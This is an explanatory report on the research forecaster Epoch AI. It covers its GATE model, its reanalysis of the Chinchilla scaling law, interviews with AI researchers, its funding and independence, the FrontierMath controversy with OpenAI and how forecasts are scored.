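Ryan Greenblatt, who works on AI safety, had the opposite complaint. After about three hours with the paper, he wrote that its assumptions amounted to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people. He could not tell how GATE handled AI systems that speed up AI research or chip factory construction. On the website, the scenario based on the 95th percentile of the inputs was much less aggressive than his own median expectation. He also had trouble seeing what GATE added to Davidson's takeoff model.

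The model's structure supports much of his criticism. Research in GATE depends on spending, with no separate term for more capable AI researchers. Potlogea and Ho acknowledged that the model cannot produce the usual kind of software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves rapidly without a matching economic boom. Software could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy were growing at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000%.

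GATE also holds non-AI technology constant, so AI raises output by adding workers, not by inventing a better battery or drug. *GATE* explains that including such inventions could make growth accelerate without limit, which would break the method for choosing investment. Leaving them out makes the growth results too low, while leaving out adoption delays makes them too high. Potlogea and Ho took criticism from both directions as a reason for moderate confidence, but these two errors may not be the same size.

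### After the launch

Epoch AI said at launch that it would soon publish a technical paper on GATE's predictions, and it promised in the documentation to analyze which inputs matter most. Potlogea and Ho's essay addressed some of these topics three months later. In late 2026, Epoch AI's newest publications were mostly about chips, data centers and benchmarks, and did not include a successor to GATE.

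About a year after GATE's launch, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* set out to test AI systems on work that Epoch AI's own staff had done. One task was to rebuild GATE's interactive website from the paper and the original page. The piece described GATE as having more than forty parameters, a "clunky" solution method and optional settings that could make it especially unstable.

Actual spending has risen a lot since the launch but is still far below the planner's level. Estimates of chip capacity give a rough figure for 2026. The world had about 15 million H100-equivalents in January, and growing to 2.6 times that over the year would add 24 million. At $30,000 each, the price *GATE* gives for an H100, they would cost $720 billion. The true total could be well above or below this, because newer chips are cheaper for the same performance but buildings and power add to the cost.

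Even twice that amount would be only 1.3% of world output, compared with the 24% that the planner would have spent in 2025. Raising anything close to the planner's budget would be hard, because the largest data center builders were already on course to spend more than their cash flow.

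## Bringing machine-learning expertise into the work

Forecasting models take many of their inputs from published machine-learning research, so forecasters who can't tell when that research is wrong will repeat its mistakes. Open Philanthropy's analysts relied on technical advisers and commissioned reviews. Epoch AI could improve on this by working more closely with the people who build AI. Employing people trained in machine learning, having papers accepted at the field's conferences, interviewing researchers systematically, and receiving information from laboratories that other outsiders lack would all suggest that it has done so. So would finding errors in researchers' work and fixing errors that researchers found in its own.

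### Staff and conference papers

Few of Epoch AI's founders were established machine-learning researchers. The biographies in its launch announcement mention mathematics, computer science and physics, but no jobs developing AI models. Besiroglu had worked at an MIT research group and the forecasting site Metaculus, and Villalobos had been a software engineer.

Some later staff had more direct experience with machine learning. Before joining Epoch AI, David Owen developed AI models for surgical video at an industrial laboratory, according to the author note in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024). In one job advertisement, Epoch AI asked for research experience in at least one part of the AI pipeline, such as hardware, data centers, benchmarks or AI research itself. It also wanted people who could make quantitative estimates from limited information.

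Conference papers are better evidence of engagement because their referees are specialists whom the authors don't choose, whereas Open Philanthropy picked its own reviewers and published the reports itself. The International Joint Conference on Neural Networks accepted the 2022 paper on three eras of compute. In 2024, NeurIPS accepted Epoch AI's study of algorithmic progress in language models, and ICML accepted its revised paper on running out of text as a position paper. Both are among the largest machine-learning conferences. Acceptance means that referees thought the work worth publishing, but they don't usually recheck hundreds of compute estimates or endorse a forecast. Epoch AI's count of its 2025 reports and papers doesn't list peer-reviewed ones separately, so it doesn't show whether this form of engagement is growing.

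### Rebuilding DeepMind's data from a figure

Epoch AI's most impressive study of a laboratory's research is a preprint about the Chinchilla scaling law. The law comes from *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. They trained more than 400 language models, with between 70 million and over 16 billion parameters.

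"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" estimated in three ways how best to divide compute between model size and training data. The first method varied the amount of data for models of fixed sizes. The second varied model size while holding compute fixed. The third fitted the formula that Epoch AI later used in its Direct Approach, which adds an error from limited parameters (A ÷ N^α) and an error from limited data (B ÷ D^β) to a floor, E.

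The first two methods implied about 20 tokens per parameter, and DeepMind used that ratio to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. The third method implied about 70 tokens per parameter. It is the most useful of the three to forecasters because it predicts the loss for any combination of model size and data.

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues tried to reproduce the third result. They didn't have DeepMind's data, but DeepMind's paper included a scatter plot with a circle for each model. The circle's position gave the model's size and training compute, which together determine the number of training tokens, and its color gave the loss. The plot was a vector graphic, which stores the coordinates and color of every shape, so they could read the values directly from the file.

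They recovered data for 245 models this way. The color scale had only 256 shades, which limited the precision of each loss to about 0.01. The axis for model size had no tick marks, so they inferred the scale from the position of the labels. They left out five models with unusually high losses and very little training data for their size, and fitted the formula to the other 240. The table compares the two fits and applies each to Chinchilla, which DeepMind trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

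| | DeepMind's fit | Epoch AI's fit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor on loss (E) | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Exponent for parameters (α) | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| Exponent for data (β) | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| Chinchilla's error from limited parameters | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Chinchilla's error from limited data | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Best number of tokens per parameter | About 70 | About 20 |

When compute is divided optimally between parameters and data, moving a little from one to the other leaves the loss unchanged. This happens when α times the error from limited parameters equals β times the error from limited data. For Chinchilla, DeepMind's fit gives 0.029 for the first product and 0.041 for the second, so a smaller model trained on more data should have done better. Epoch AI's fit gives 0.028 for both, so Chinchilla was already close to optimal. A developer who followed DeepMind's fit would have used the same compute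 to train a model with 37 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens.

### Why the original intervals were too narrow

The best model size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power a, where

a = β ÷ (α + β)

Hoffmann and colleagues gave a narrow interval for a, from 0.454 to 0.455. The interval excluded 0.5, the value for growing parameters and data in equal proportion, which the first two methods recommended.

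Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by resampling their 240 models 4,000 times and repeating the fit. The standard error of a was 0.018, which gives an 80% interval about 0.046 wide, or 46 times as wide as DeepMind's. Uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of observations, so matching DeepMind's interval would take about 2,100 times as many models, or roughly half a million, while DeepMind had probably trained fewer than 500. Besiroglu and colleagues rounded 46 up to 50 and got 600,000.

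The reconstructed data covered only part of DeepMind's experiments, so the difference between the two fits could have come from the missing models. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that if their data were a random subset, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance would be below 10⁻⁴⁸. The test couldn't rule out that the subset was unrepresentative for a reason other than chance, and only DeepMind could check whether it was.

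Epoch AI announced the paper on April 17, 2024. By May 16, when a revised version came out, Sebastian Borgeaud, one of DeepMind's lead authors, had explained the problem on Twitter. To fit the formula, a program adjusts the constants step by step to reduce the total error and stops when further steps barely reduce it. DeepMind had averaged the error over all the models instead of adding it up. This made every improvement look hundreds of times smaller, so the program stopped before it had found the best values.

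The same mistake explains the narrow intervals. The resampled fits also stopped early, so their constants stayed close to where they had started and to one another, and DeepMind mistook this small spread for precision.

A second, simpler error was that the published paper rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. Besiroglu and colleagues found the more precise value in comments in the paper's source file. For a model trained on 100 billion tokens, the rounding raises the predicted error from limited data by 13%. The rounding accounts for almost 90% of the difference in how well the two fits match the data, but the early stopping did more harm in practice because it led to the advice to use 70 tokens per parameter.

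### What the correction changed

The replication supported DeepMind's main advice by making the third method's results agree with those of the other two. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025), other researchers accepted Epoch AI's explanation of the discrepancy, tested the original method under various changes and found that its guidance still held.

The corrected fit is also much less certain than DeepMind's had seemed. At 10²⁶ FLOP, it is compatible with 4 to 40 tokens per parameter, so the best model could have anywhere from 650 billion to 2 trillion parameters. The uncertainty remains, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026), a paper on the difficulty of estimating scaling laws, cites the replication along with newer work that reports biases in DeepMind's second method.

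Others had already used the faulty constants, for example to estimate the carbon footprint of training and to choose the size of a small open model. Besiroglu and colleagues acknowledged that Epoch AI had relied on the constants too. One affected result was the Direct Approach's upper bound on training compute.

The correction changes that bound substantially. If a developer always divides compute optimally, the loss above the floor falls in proportion to compute raised to the power αβ ÷ (α + β), which is 0.155 with DeepMind's constants and 0.178 with the corrected ones. Reducing that excess loss tenfold therefore takes about 400,000 times as much compute with the corrected constants, compared with about three million times with DeepMind's. The mistake had made human-level writing appear to require more compute than it should have, and a model built on the faulty constants would have predicted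 transformative AI too late.

Open Philanthropy's analysts had not done this kind of checking in their main reports. Cotra took her scaling law from published research, so she would probably have carried over any fitting error the laboratories had made.

### Corrections to Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI released its reconstructed data and code, and an outsider soon examined them. Shape of Code's *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a blog post, repeats the extraction from DeepMind's original file and reports that Epoch AI's model sizes were wrong by about 10%. The dispute was over a line on the plot, which the blogger took to mark exactly 40 billion parameters. Besiroglu replied that it was at 39.5 or 39.6 billion. A neighboring plot puts it at 39.554 billion, and the spacing of Epoch AI's other labels also gives 39.55 billion. Epoch AI's reading was therefore probably right, although the post still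 calls it an error. With the blogger's sizes, the main fit's exponents would still have been 0.35 and 0.37.

Other challenges have been more serious. Gundlach and colleagues could explain only part of the 22,000-fold gain that Epoch AI's study had credited to better algorithms. Anthropic also remarked that outsiders had overestimated Claude's training compute. This may apply to Epoch AI, but the remark was too general to use for correcting any particular record.

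Open Philanthropy's analysts also received criticism, mostly from reviewers and colleagues they had asked for it. Epoch AI gets more criticism from people it did not choose, because they can download the data and rerun the calculation.

### Asking researchers about their work

Forecasters also want to know how soon AI could automate AI research, since that might speed up everything else. Survey answers vary widely. In one survey by AI Impacts, more than half of the researchers gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to do all of an AI researcher's tasks by 2044, but individual predictions ranged from years to centuries. Different question wordings also produced different dates, and Owen (2024) concluded in *Automation of AI R&D* that these forecasts were not robust.

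To learn the reasoning behind the numbers, Owen interviewed eight researchers and engineers for an hour each. Four had helped develop large language models. Three worked or had recently worked at large industry labs, two worked on open-source projects, two were graduate students and one was at a startup. He found them through recent publications, professional contacts and referrals. The UK AI Safety Institute funded the work.

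In the first half of each interview, Owen asked participants about their daily work, what made it hard to automate and what they expected in the next five years. In the second half, he described two tasks from tests of AI agents then under development. One was to replace a model's attention mechanism, the part that relates words to each other, with a version that needs less computation, then retrain and test the model. The other was to find a timing error in code that ran on graphics chips. He then asked participants how much of their work AI could do if it could solve such tasks.

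All eight said that writing and fixing code took a lot of time. Choosing what to study took less time but mattered just as much, and they thought that both this and interpreting results would be harder to automate. They agreed that any automation in the next five years would be mainly in engineering.

The eight participants disagreed about how much of their work AI would automate. Two expected AI agents to carry out experiments from plain-language instructions, which might automate half or more of it. Four expected better assistants but little full automation. The other two expected only modest help, and one participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% extremely optimistic.

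Some of the obstacles participants described would be hard to detect from benchmark scores. If an agent tests a new method and reports that it failed, the researcher still has to find out whether the method was bad or the agent made a mistake. One participant argued that writing the code yourself is part of understanding an experiment, so delegating it could make the research worse. Three thought agents might need too much computing power, which laboratories could otherwise use for experiments.

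Six of the eight researchers thought AI that could solve these kinds of tasks would significantly automate their research. One estimated that AI able to solve the attention task would save 60% of their time, while another expected it to save hours or days in a project lasting months. Five would have preferred tests of how much faster people work with AI.

The interviews are useful mainly for these reasons and distinctions, because eight people are too few to show much about how common each view is in the field. Even if Owen had chosen them at random, two extreme optimists out of eight would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 3% to 65%. It is also too early to say which group was right, since the five-year period runs until August 2029.

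Open Philanthropy's analysts had talked to more experts than Owen did, including the 30 or more whom Carlsmith consulted. Owen improved on their work mainly by asking everyone about the same topics, describing how he had recruited them and counting their answers.

Others have continued this line of research. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* builds on Owen's interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers, including some at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

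Epoch AI has also used interviews to learn about a market with few published figures. In early 2026 Barber and Denain gathered information from 18 people, nine through interviews and the rest in writing, about the simulated workplaces in which laboratories train AI agents. Several put the usual price of a training task at $200 to $2,000, and two founders said exclusive rights cost four to five times as much. Sellers may have reasons to distort such figures, but the ratio is more credible because two people gave it independently than it would be from a single anonymous source.

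Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks the work of a leading laboratory into more than sixty tasks, modeled on a US government database of occupations. The researchers drew up the list from published literature and brainstorming, rather than starting with interviews, and rated how far AI had automated each task on a scale from 0 to 5. They called the ratings quite subjective and asked AI researchers to send corrections. Surveying people at laboratories about each task would be a better test, and the researchers suggest this as a future use of the list.

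### What laboratories share

Epoch AI has worked for most of the leading American laboratories. Google DeepMind commissioned the paper on comparing benchmark scores, and its staff are extending the method to forecast dangerous capabilities. In 2025 Google DeepMind and xAI also paid Epoch AI to test the mathematical abilities of Gemini Deep Think and Grok 4. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024 and several projects for OpenAI related to FrontierMath. Epoch AI's academic work includes a report with Stanford's AI Index on the cost of AI development.

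These contracts are narrow in scope. A laboratory that orders a benchmark or an evaluation wants to know how well its model performs. It does not have to reveal the model's training compute, its data or the results of failed experiments, and no project on the list is described as providing them. DeepMind's use of the benchmark method is a sign of respect, but it mainly brings knowledge into the laboratory.

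Open Philanthropy's analysts may have had better informal access through advisers such as Amodei, who led important work at OpenAI before he helped found Anthropic. It is unclear what these advisers could say about unpublished work, and readers couldn't check what they said. Epoch AI's formal contracts are at least easier for readers to see.

Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch AI's Insights team, acknowledged this limit in a September 2026 podcast, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain* (Lambert, 2026). RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. Lambert asked Denain what OpenAI and Anthropic could see that outsiders could not. Denain said he didn't have full information, but doubted that the laboratories had seen anything specific that should make people much more alarmed.

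He suggested that a pretraining team might track how much compute each new method saves. A sudden rise in those savings could warn insiders well before outsiders could test a better model. Of the published evidence, he was most struck by OpenAI's figures showing that its researchers' spending on Codex, its coding agent, had been doubling every month. He took this as some evidence that Codex was valuable to them, but noted that they might have switched from ChatGPT, which the figures left out.

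### Whether forecasters need to be builders

The case against Epoch AI is that it has studied the field closely but not really taken part in it. Its staff mostly analyze models that other people trained. They can count published parameters and fit curves, but a researcher inside a laboratory knows which methods failed and what the next training run will look like. That knowledge could be more useful than a long historical dataset for forecasting the next year or two.

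The reply is that building AI and forecasting it are different skills, a point Karnofsky had already made about surveys. A researcher who spends all day on one part of a training system may have no good estimate of chip supply or economic growth. Barber and Denain interviewed a researcher at a newer laboratory who thought a very heavy user of AI coding tools might judge the limits of current models better than an AI researcher. The wide disagreement among Owen's participants also suggests that technical expertise alone doesn't produce a reliable date.

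The Chinchilla paper is the best example for this side. DeepMind's researchers knew far more about training language models than the four people at Epoch AI who checked their work, but they made an error in the kind of work forecasters do every day. They published a confidence interval that someone used to working with statistical uncertainty could see was implausible.

But Epoch AI could find the mistake only because DeepMind had done more than 400 training runs and published the results in a figure that stored them precisely. Laboratories now disclose much less about how they train their models. If one made a similar mistake in an internal scaling law today, Epoch AI would not have the data to find it.

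## Keeping the work independent of those who pay for it

Epoch AI gives away most of its data and reports, so it depends on donors and clients. One grantmaker supplies most of the donations. The clients include companies whose models Epoch AI tests. One of them, OpenAI, paid for Epoch AI's best-known benchmark, and the public learned of this only later.

### Who pays

Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, made these grants.

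| Date given by Epoch AI | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1,960,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $188,558 | Worldview investigations |
| April 2023 | $6,922,565 | General support |
| April 2024 | $4,132,488 | General support |
| March 2025 | $70,000 | Improvements to the FrontierMath benchmark |
| April 2025 | $8,500,000 | General support |
| March 2026 | $2,740,000 | Public data center tracker |
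| July 2026 | $600,000 | Computing budget |
| October 2026 | $22,732,096 | General support |
| Total | $47,845,707 | |

The October 2026 grant is nearly as large as all the earlier ones combined. Other donors gave about $2.2 million, so Coefficient Giving supplied roughly 96% of the listed money. The next largest donors were the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($646,000), Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn ($600,000), and Likith Govindaiah ($400,000). Schmidt Sciences also paid for a pilot project on unsolved mathematics problems, but Epoch AI does not state the amount.

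Outsiders can check the large grants against the funder's own records, though these don't perfectly match Epoch AI's. *Epoch AI — General Support (2025)*, published by Good Ventures, the foundation that provides much of Open Philanthropy's money, dates the $4,132,488 grant to February 2025, ten months later than Epoch AI does. Epoch AI also does not list a $42,000 grant that Open Philanthropy recommended for Sevilla's research group. That grant was below the listing threshold and went to another nonprofit, AI Safety Support.

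Epoch AI lists its clients separately. They include the AI companies OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia, the British government and the EU's AI Office. Epoch AI does not publish what any of them paid, and it may leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. It says most of its funding comes from grants and donations, but outsiders cannot work out what share comes from AI companies.

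Some clients also receive information that the public does not. Sevilla wrote for Epoch AI in June 2025 that clients had received short private reports, while the data collected for them became public. Epoch AI's *Work with our experts* offers to monitor data centers that are not yet in the public database. An investor could profit from learning early that a large site was behind schedule, so the service would be worth less if Epoch AI published everything immediately.

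### A funder and its successor

Epoch AI took over work from Open Philanthropy's analysts. Two of those analysts, Cotra and Davidson, were on Epoch AI's board in 2025, and the other two board members worked for Epoch AI. Based on what the other listed donors have given since 2022, they would cover only a few salaries if Coefficient Giving withdrew.

The funder also has a view on the subject. Open Philanthropy's *Epoch — General Support (2022)* lists the first grant under "potential risks from advanced AI". A grantmaker that has spent heavily because transformative AI might come soon has some reason to welcome evidence of fast progress. Epoch AI's staff know who renews the grants, so this preference could influence their work even if the funder never asks for such evidence.

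Flattering numbers would be useless to a grantmaker that uses forecasts to decide how to spend its money. Critics can also check many of the results against Epoch AI's open data. The funder probably has more influence over which questions Epoch AI studies than over the answers. The grants for a data center tracker and for benchmark improvements each paid for a particular project, though Epoch AI may have proposed both.

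### How FrontierMath came about

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred original mathematics problems for testing AI models. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that more than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems.

Each FrontierMath problem has an answer that a computer can check. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* explains that a model can reason at length and run code before it submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. The test only works if models haven't seen the answers, so contributors signed confidentiality agreements. Epoch AI also told them not to email the problems or write them in online editors.

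Nat Friedman, a technology investor, funded a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch AI then approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and accepted a commission from OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* sets out the terms. OpenAI owns the 300 problems it commissioned. It has all the problems and the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch AI set aside as a holdout set for independent tests. Epoch AI may test any company's models and publish the scores, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

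Epoch AI also needed OpenAI's permission to reveal the company's involvement. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before presenting its o3 model on December 20. That day, OpenAI said o3 had scored over 25% on the benchmark, when no other model had scored much above 2%. Epoch AI updated its paper to thank OpenAI for its support, but did not mention that OpenAI owned the problems and had most of the solutions.

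### What the contributors objected to

In January 2025 a contractor complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, that many people who worked on the benchmark had not known who was paying for it. Most had assumed Epoch AI would keep the questions and answers private and run all the tests itself.

Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologized in a reply. He wrote that the contract had barred Epoch AI from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access, and that Epoch AI should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI had told some of the mathematicians that an AI lab was paying, but hadn't named the lab. He added that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems.

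In a later clarification, Epoch AI accepted more of the blame, saying that the agreement did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor. Besiroglu's account may still be accurate if the agreement protected only OpenAI's identity and the details of its access.

*‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* (Meyer, 2025) quotes Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, describing OpenAI's presentation of o3 in those words. Marcus wanted OpenAI to say whether it had trained on the material, even indirectly. OpenAI staff denied training on the problems or using them to guide o3's development.

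Several people on LessWrong were more worried about a use that the verbal agreement might not cover. A laboratory that has the problems and answers can improve its models without training on them, by testing many small experimental models and keeping whichever changes raise the score. A mathematician who contributed to give early warning of dangerous abilities might therefore have helped OpenAI develop them sooner. A contributor pointed out that even a written promise would be hard to verify. One commenter agreed that Epoch AI had made a mistake but thought the benefit of informing the public outweighed any harm from faster progress.

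That defense does not excuse keeping the terms from the contributors, some of whom would have refused to take part had they known. It might still persuade someone that the benchmark should exist.

### Two scores for o3

Besiroglu's reply suggested that the holdout set already existed. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, Paul Romer, a Nobel laureate in economics, quotes a Reddit comment by Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, confirming that OpenAI had the dataset and had run the o3 test itself. Glazer thought the 25% score was genuine but said Epoch AI was still developing the holdout set and could not yet vouch for the result. Romer called the episode "the collapse of Frontier Math".

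TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that Epoch AI released its own results on April 18, 2025, after OpenAI had made o3 public. The model scored about 10%. According to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*, OpenAI had probably reached 25% with a version that used more computing power, and OpenAI's December results also included a lower figure that matched Epoch AI's. *Nobody’s Perfect* quotes ARC Prize, which had tested a prerelease version of o3 on its own benchmark. ARC Prize said the public model was different and all the released versions were smaller.

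Both scores could therefore be right, and the gap is not evidence that OpenAI trained on the problems. But anyone who took 25% as the score of the product OpenAI would sell was badly misled. Epoch AI published a result far below the one its client had advertised, which is good evidence that OpenAI did not control the scores Epoch AI reported.

OpenAI also commissioned a harder set of 50 problems, called Tier 4. Epoch AI made two of them public and withheld the solutions to 20 others, leaving OpenAI with exclusive access to 28. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* compares how a later model, GPT-5.2 Pro, did on the two private groups:

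| Problems | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Available to OpenAI with solutions | 5 of 28 | 18% |
| Held out by Epoch AI | 10 of 20 | 50% |

If OpenAI had trained the model on its 28 problems, the model should have done better on those than on the held-out problems. It did better on the held-out problems, and Epoch AI concluded that there was no sign of such training. The result is reassuring but not conclusive, because the held-out problems were probably easier, which could hide a modest advantage on the other 28. If the two groups were equally difficult, the model would do this much better on the held-out problems only about 2% of the time.

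A better test would be to give the same problems to models from companies that had no access. If those models also did about three times as well on the held-out group, difficulty would explain the gap. None of this would settle what happened with o3, an earlier model tested on different problems.

### New rules and an old mistake

Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to disclose both publicly. In June 2025 Sevilla added that Epoch AI would keep ownership of future benchmarks and offer AI companies equal access, for example by publishing the problems or charging any company a fee to use them. He conceded that OpenAI's exclusive access had reduced confidence in its models' FrontierMath scores. OpenAI had already commissioned Tier 4, so that tier kept the old arrangement.

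The benchmark also contained more errors than Epoch AI first estimated. Its original estimate, reported in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, was that 7% of the problems had errors. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of them. On June 12, after human checks, it released a new version that corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed 12. Together these made up 42% of the problems, six times the first estimate.

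Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the ranking of models broadly the same. Comparisons between models were therefore more reliable than the scores. The earlier analysis had estimated that models could solve at most 70% of the problems with repeated attempts. Some of the remaining problems may have looked impossible only because their official answers were wrong.

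OpenAI's ownership of the problems made these errors harder to find, though its funding did not cause them. Epoch AI could not show the problems to outside mathematicians without permission, and publishing them all would have spoiled the test. OpenAI also paid for the audit. It had good reason to want correct answers, but it was again paying to improve a test on which it competed with other companies.

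### The staff who left to automate work

In April 2025 Besiroglu left Epoch to found Mechanize with colleagues including Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil. According to Sevilla, four employees left, including Besiroglu. Mechanize planned to build simulated workplaces, tests and training data to help AI learn to do people's jobs. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reports that its stated aim was the "full automation of all work".

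These were some of Epoch AI's most important researchers, whose work included the Direct Approach and the Chinchilla replication.

Critics in the effective altruism movement, which has close ties to Open Philanthropy, felt betrayed. They argued that donors had paid Epoch AI to study AI because they were worried about its risks, and that its researchers were now using what they had learned to speed up AI development. Some asked whether Mechanize would pay Epoch AI for any benchmarks it used. The dispute also raised the question of what Epoch AI owed its donors if its views had changed since they gave. In early 2023 it had been raising money to last until September 2025, so its leaders' views could change before the money was spent.

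Others replied that the founders of Mechanize had openly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for years. Donors who wanted a commitment to slowing AI could have asked for one. The funder's published descriptions of its general grants mention research on trends, forecasts and economic effects, and Epoch AI delivered that research. By that standard Epoch AI did what it was funded to do, although the funder had filed the grants under AI risk and may have expected more sympathy for its concerns.

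Sevilla stayed at Epoch AI. He wrote in the online argument that he had started the organization to gather evidence about AI and its risks, and that he had become more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. He personally favored faster development, partly so that his family and friends would benefit. He stressed that his colleagues held a range of views, and that work he disagreed with, such as *AI 2027*, relied on Epoch AI's data.

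He wrote in his June 2025 essay that neutrality means Epoch AI will do work that speeds AI up or slows it down if the main purpose is to inform the public. He pointed out that another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left to start Apollo Research, which works on AI safety. He said Epoch AI did not exist to incubate companies, but staff were free to leave and act on their beliefs. If they wanted to make money from work they had done at Epoch AI, the organization might negotiate a fair price with them.

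Hobbhahn's example supports the claim that Epoch AI hires people with different views, but it does less to address a possible conflict of interest while they still work there. Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025, with Besiroglu, Barnett and Erdil among its authors. The model implied that automating work could justify trillions of dollars of investment. A month later, the three announced a company to pursue that automation. They may have just believed their research, and the equations are public, but readers would have wanted to know about the company if the three were already planning it.

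The dispute also provides the best available evidence that the main funder's support does not depend on agreement about risk. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI its largest grant yet in October 2026, even though a co-founder had left for an AI startup and the director had publicly rejected much of the usual case for worrying about AI. That support would face a harder test if Epoch AI found that AI progress was slow and likely to stay slow, because the funder would then have less reason to pay for detailed tracking.

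### What outsiders can check

Epoch AI says that it wants full editorial independence over anything it publishes, and that it does not lobby or make policy recommendations. Some of its safeguards are much easier for outsiders to check than others.

| Safeguard | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Naming large donors | Grants that also appear in the funders' own records |
| Naming clients | Very little, because the contracts and payments are private |
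| Disclosing sponsors and data access | Disclosures that Epoch AI makes, but not whether it has left any out |
| Editorial independence | Cases where it publishes something a client would dislike, such as the o3 score |
| No policy advocacy | Its public work, but not its private advice to governments |
| Publishing data and methods | Most of its databases, but not the private FrontierMath problems |

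Disclosure is the hardest of these to verify. The FrontierMath announcement in November 2024 did not mention OpenAI, so readers could not tell from it whether OpenAI was involved. One LessWrong commenter suggested regularly asking Epoch AI whether it had any undisclosed funders and letting it answer "yes", "no" or "can't reply". Anyone who got the last answer would at least know to be careful.

The rule on editorial independence is also fairly new. Sevilla's June 2025 essay lists five questions that Epoch AI asks before accepting a client, and none is about control over what Epoch AI publishes. The current list adds a question about this. Because the rule is a criterion for choosing clients, it is weaker than a published contract term would be.

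Epoch AI's neutrality on policy leaves room for judgment. It will estimate how many developers a compute threshold would affect and point out that the threshold must rise for a law to keep covering only a few. A company lobbying for a higher threshold could use that estimate even if Epoch AI recommends nothing. Staff may also give personal opinions, and readers may find it hard to separate the director's views from the organization's.

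Epoch AI also invests some of its funds in AI and semiconductor companies, as part of what it calls a diversified portfolio. It reasons that if AI advances quickly, its work will matter more and the shares will provide more money for that work. An older page, *Our Funding*, disclosed the investments under the heading "Conflict of Interest". The gains would go to a nonprofit, but Epoch AI publishes estimates of chip sales and AI spending that could affect share prices. It doesn't say how much it has invested or in which companies, so someone reading its estimate of a chip maker's sales can't tell whether Epoch AI owns shares in that company.

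## Scoring the forecasts against what happened

To be scored, a forecast must name an event, a date, a probability and a source for determining the outcome. For example, a prediction that AI will soon transform mathematics lacks most of these.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute held in 2022, asked more precise questions, including when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. According to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, superforecasters had given this outcome a probability of 2.3%, and the tournament's AI experts 8.6%.

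The Brier score measures how far each forecast was from what happened:

score = (probability − outcome)²

The Brier score for a yes-or-no question is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 on every question.

| Forecaster | Probability | Score, given that AI reached gold | Score if it had not |
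|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 2.3% | (0.023 − 1)² = 0.955 | 0.0005 |
| AI experts | 8.6% | (0.086 − 1)² = 0.835 | 0.0074 |

Both groups scored far worse than a forecast of 50% would have, and the experts scored slightly better than the superforecasters. But one question is weak evidence, because events with a 2.3% chance sometimes happen. If both groups gave these same probabilities on 100 questions, the superforecasters would have the better total score unless six or more of the events happened.

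Many AI forecasters give a median, such as the score they expect on a benchmark, instead of a probability. Even a good forecaster's medians are too low about half the time, so only a run of misses in the same direction can reveal a bias.

### What Epoch AI and its staff predicted

Most of the predictions that Epoch AI and its staff have made about AI's abilities, where they gave a date, are for 2030 or later. In 2023, the Direct Approach's default settings gave a median of 2036 for transformative AI, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. Henshall reported 2033 the following year.

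Staff members' own views differed widely from this and from one another. In November 2023 Ege Erdil debated Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, and Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, in the LessWrong dialogue *AI Timelines*. Each gave a median for when AI would be able to do 99% of the jobs that people then did entirely remotely. Kokotajlo's was 4 years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

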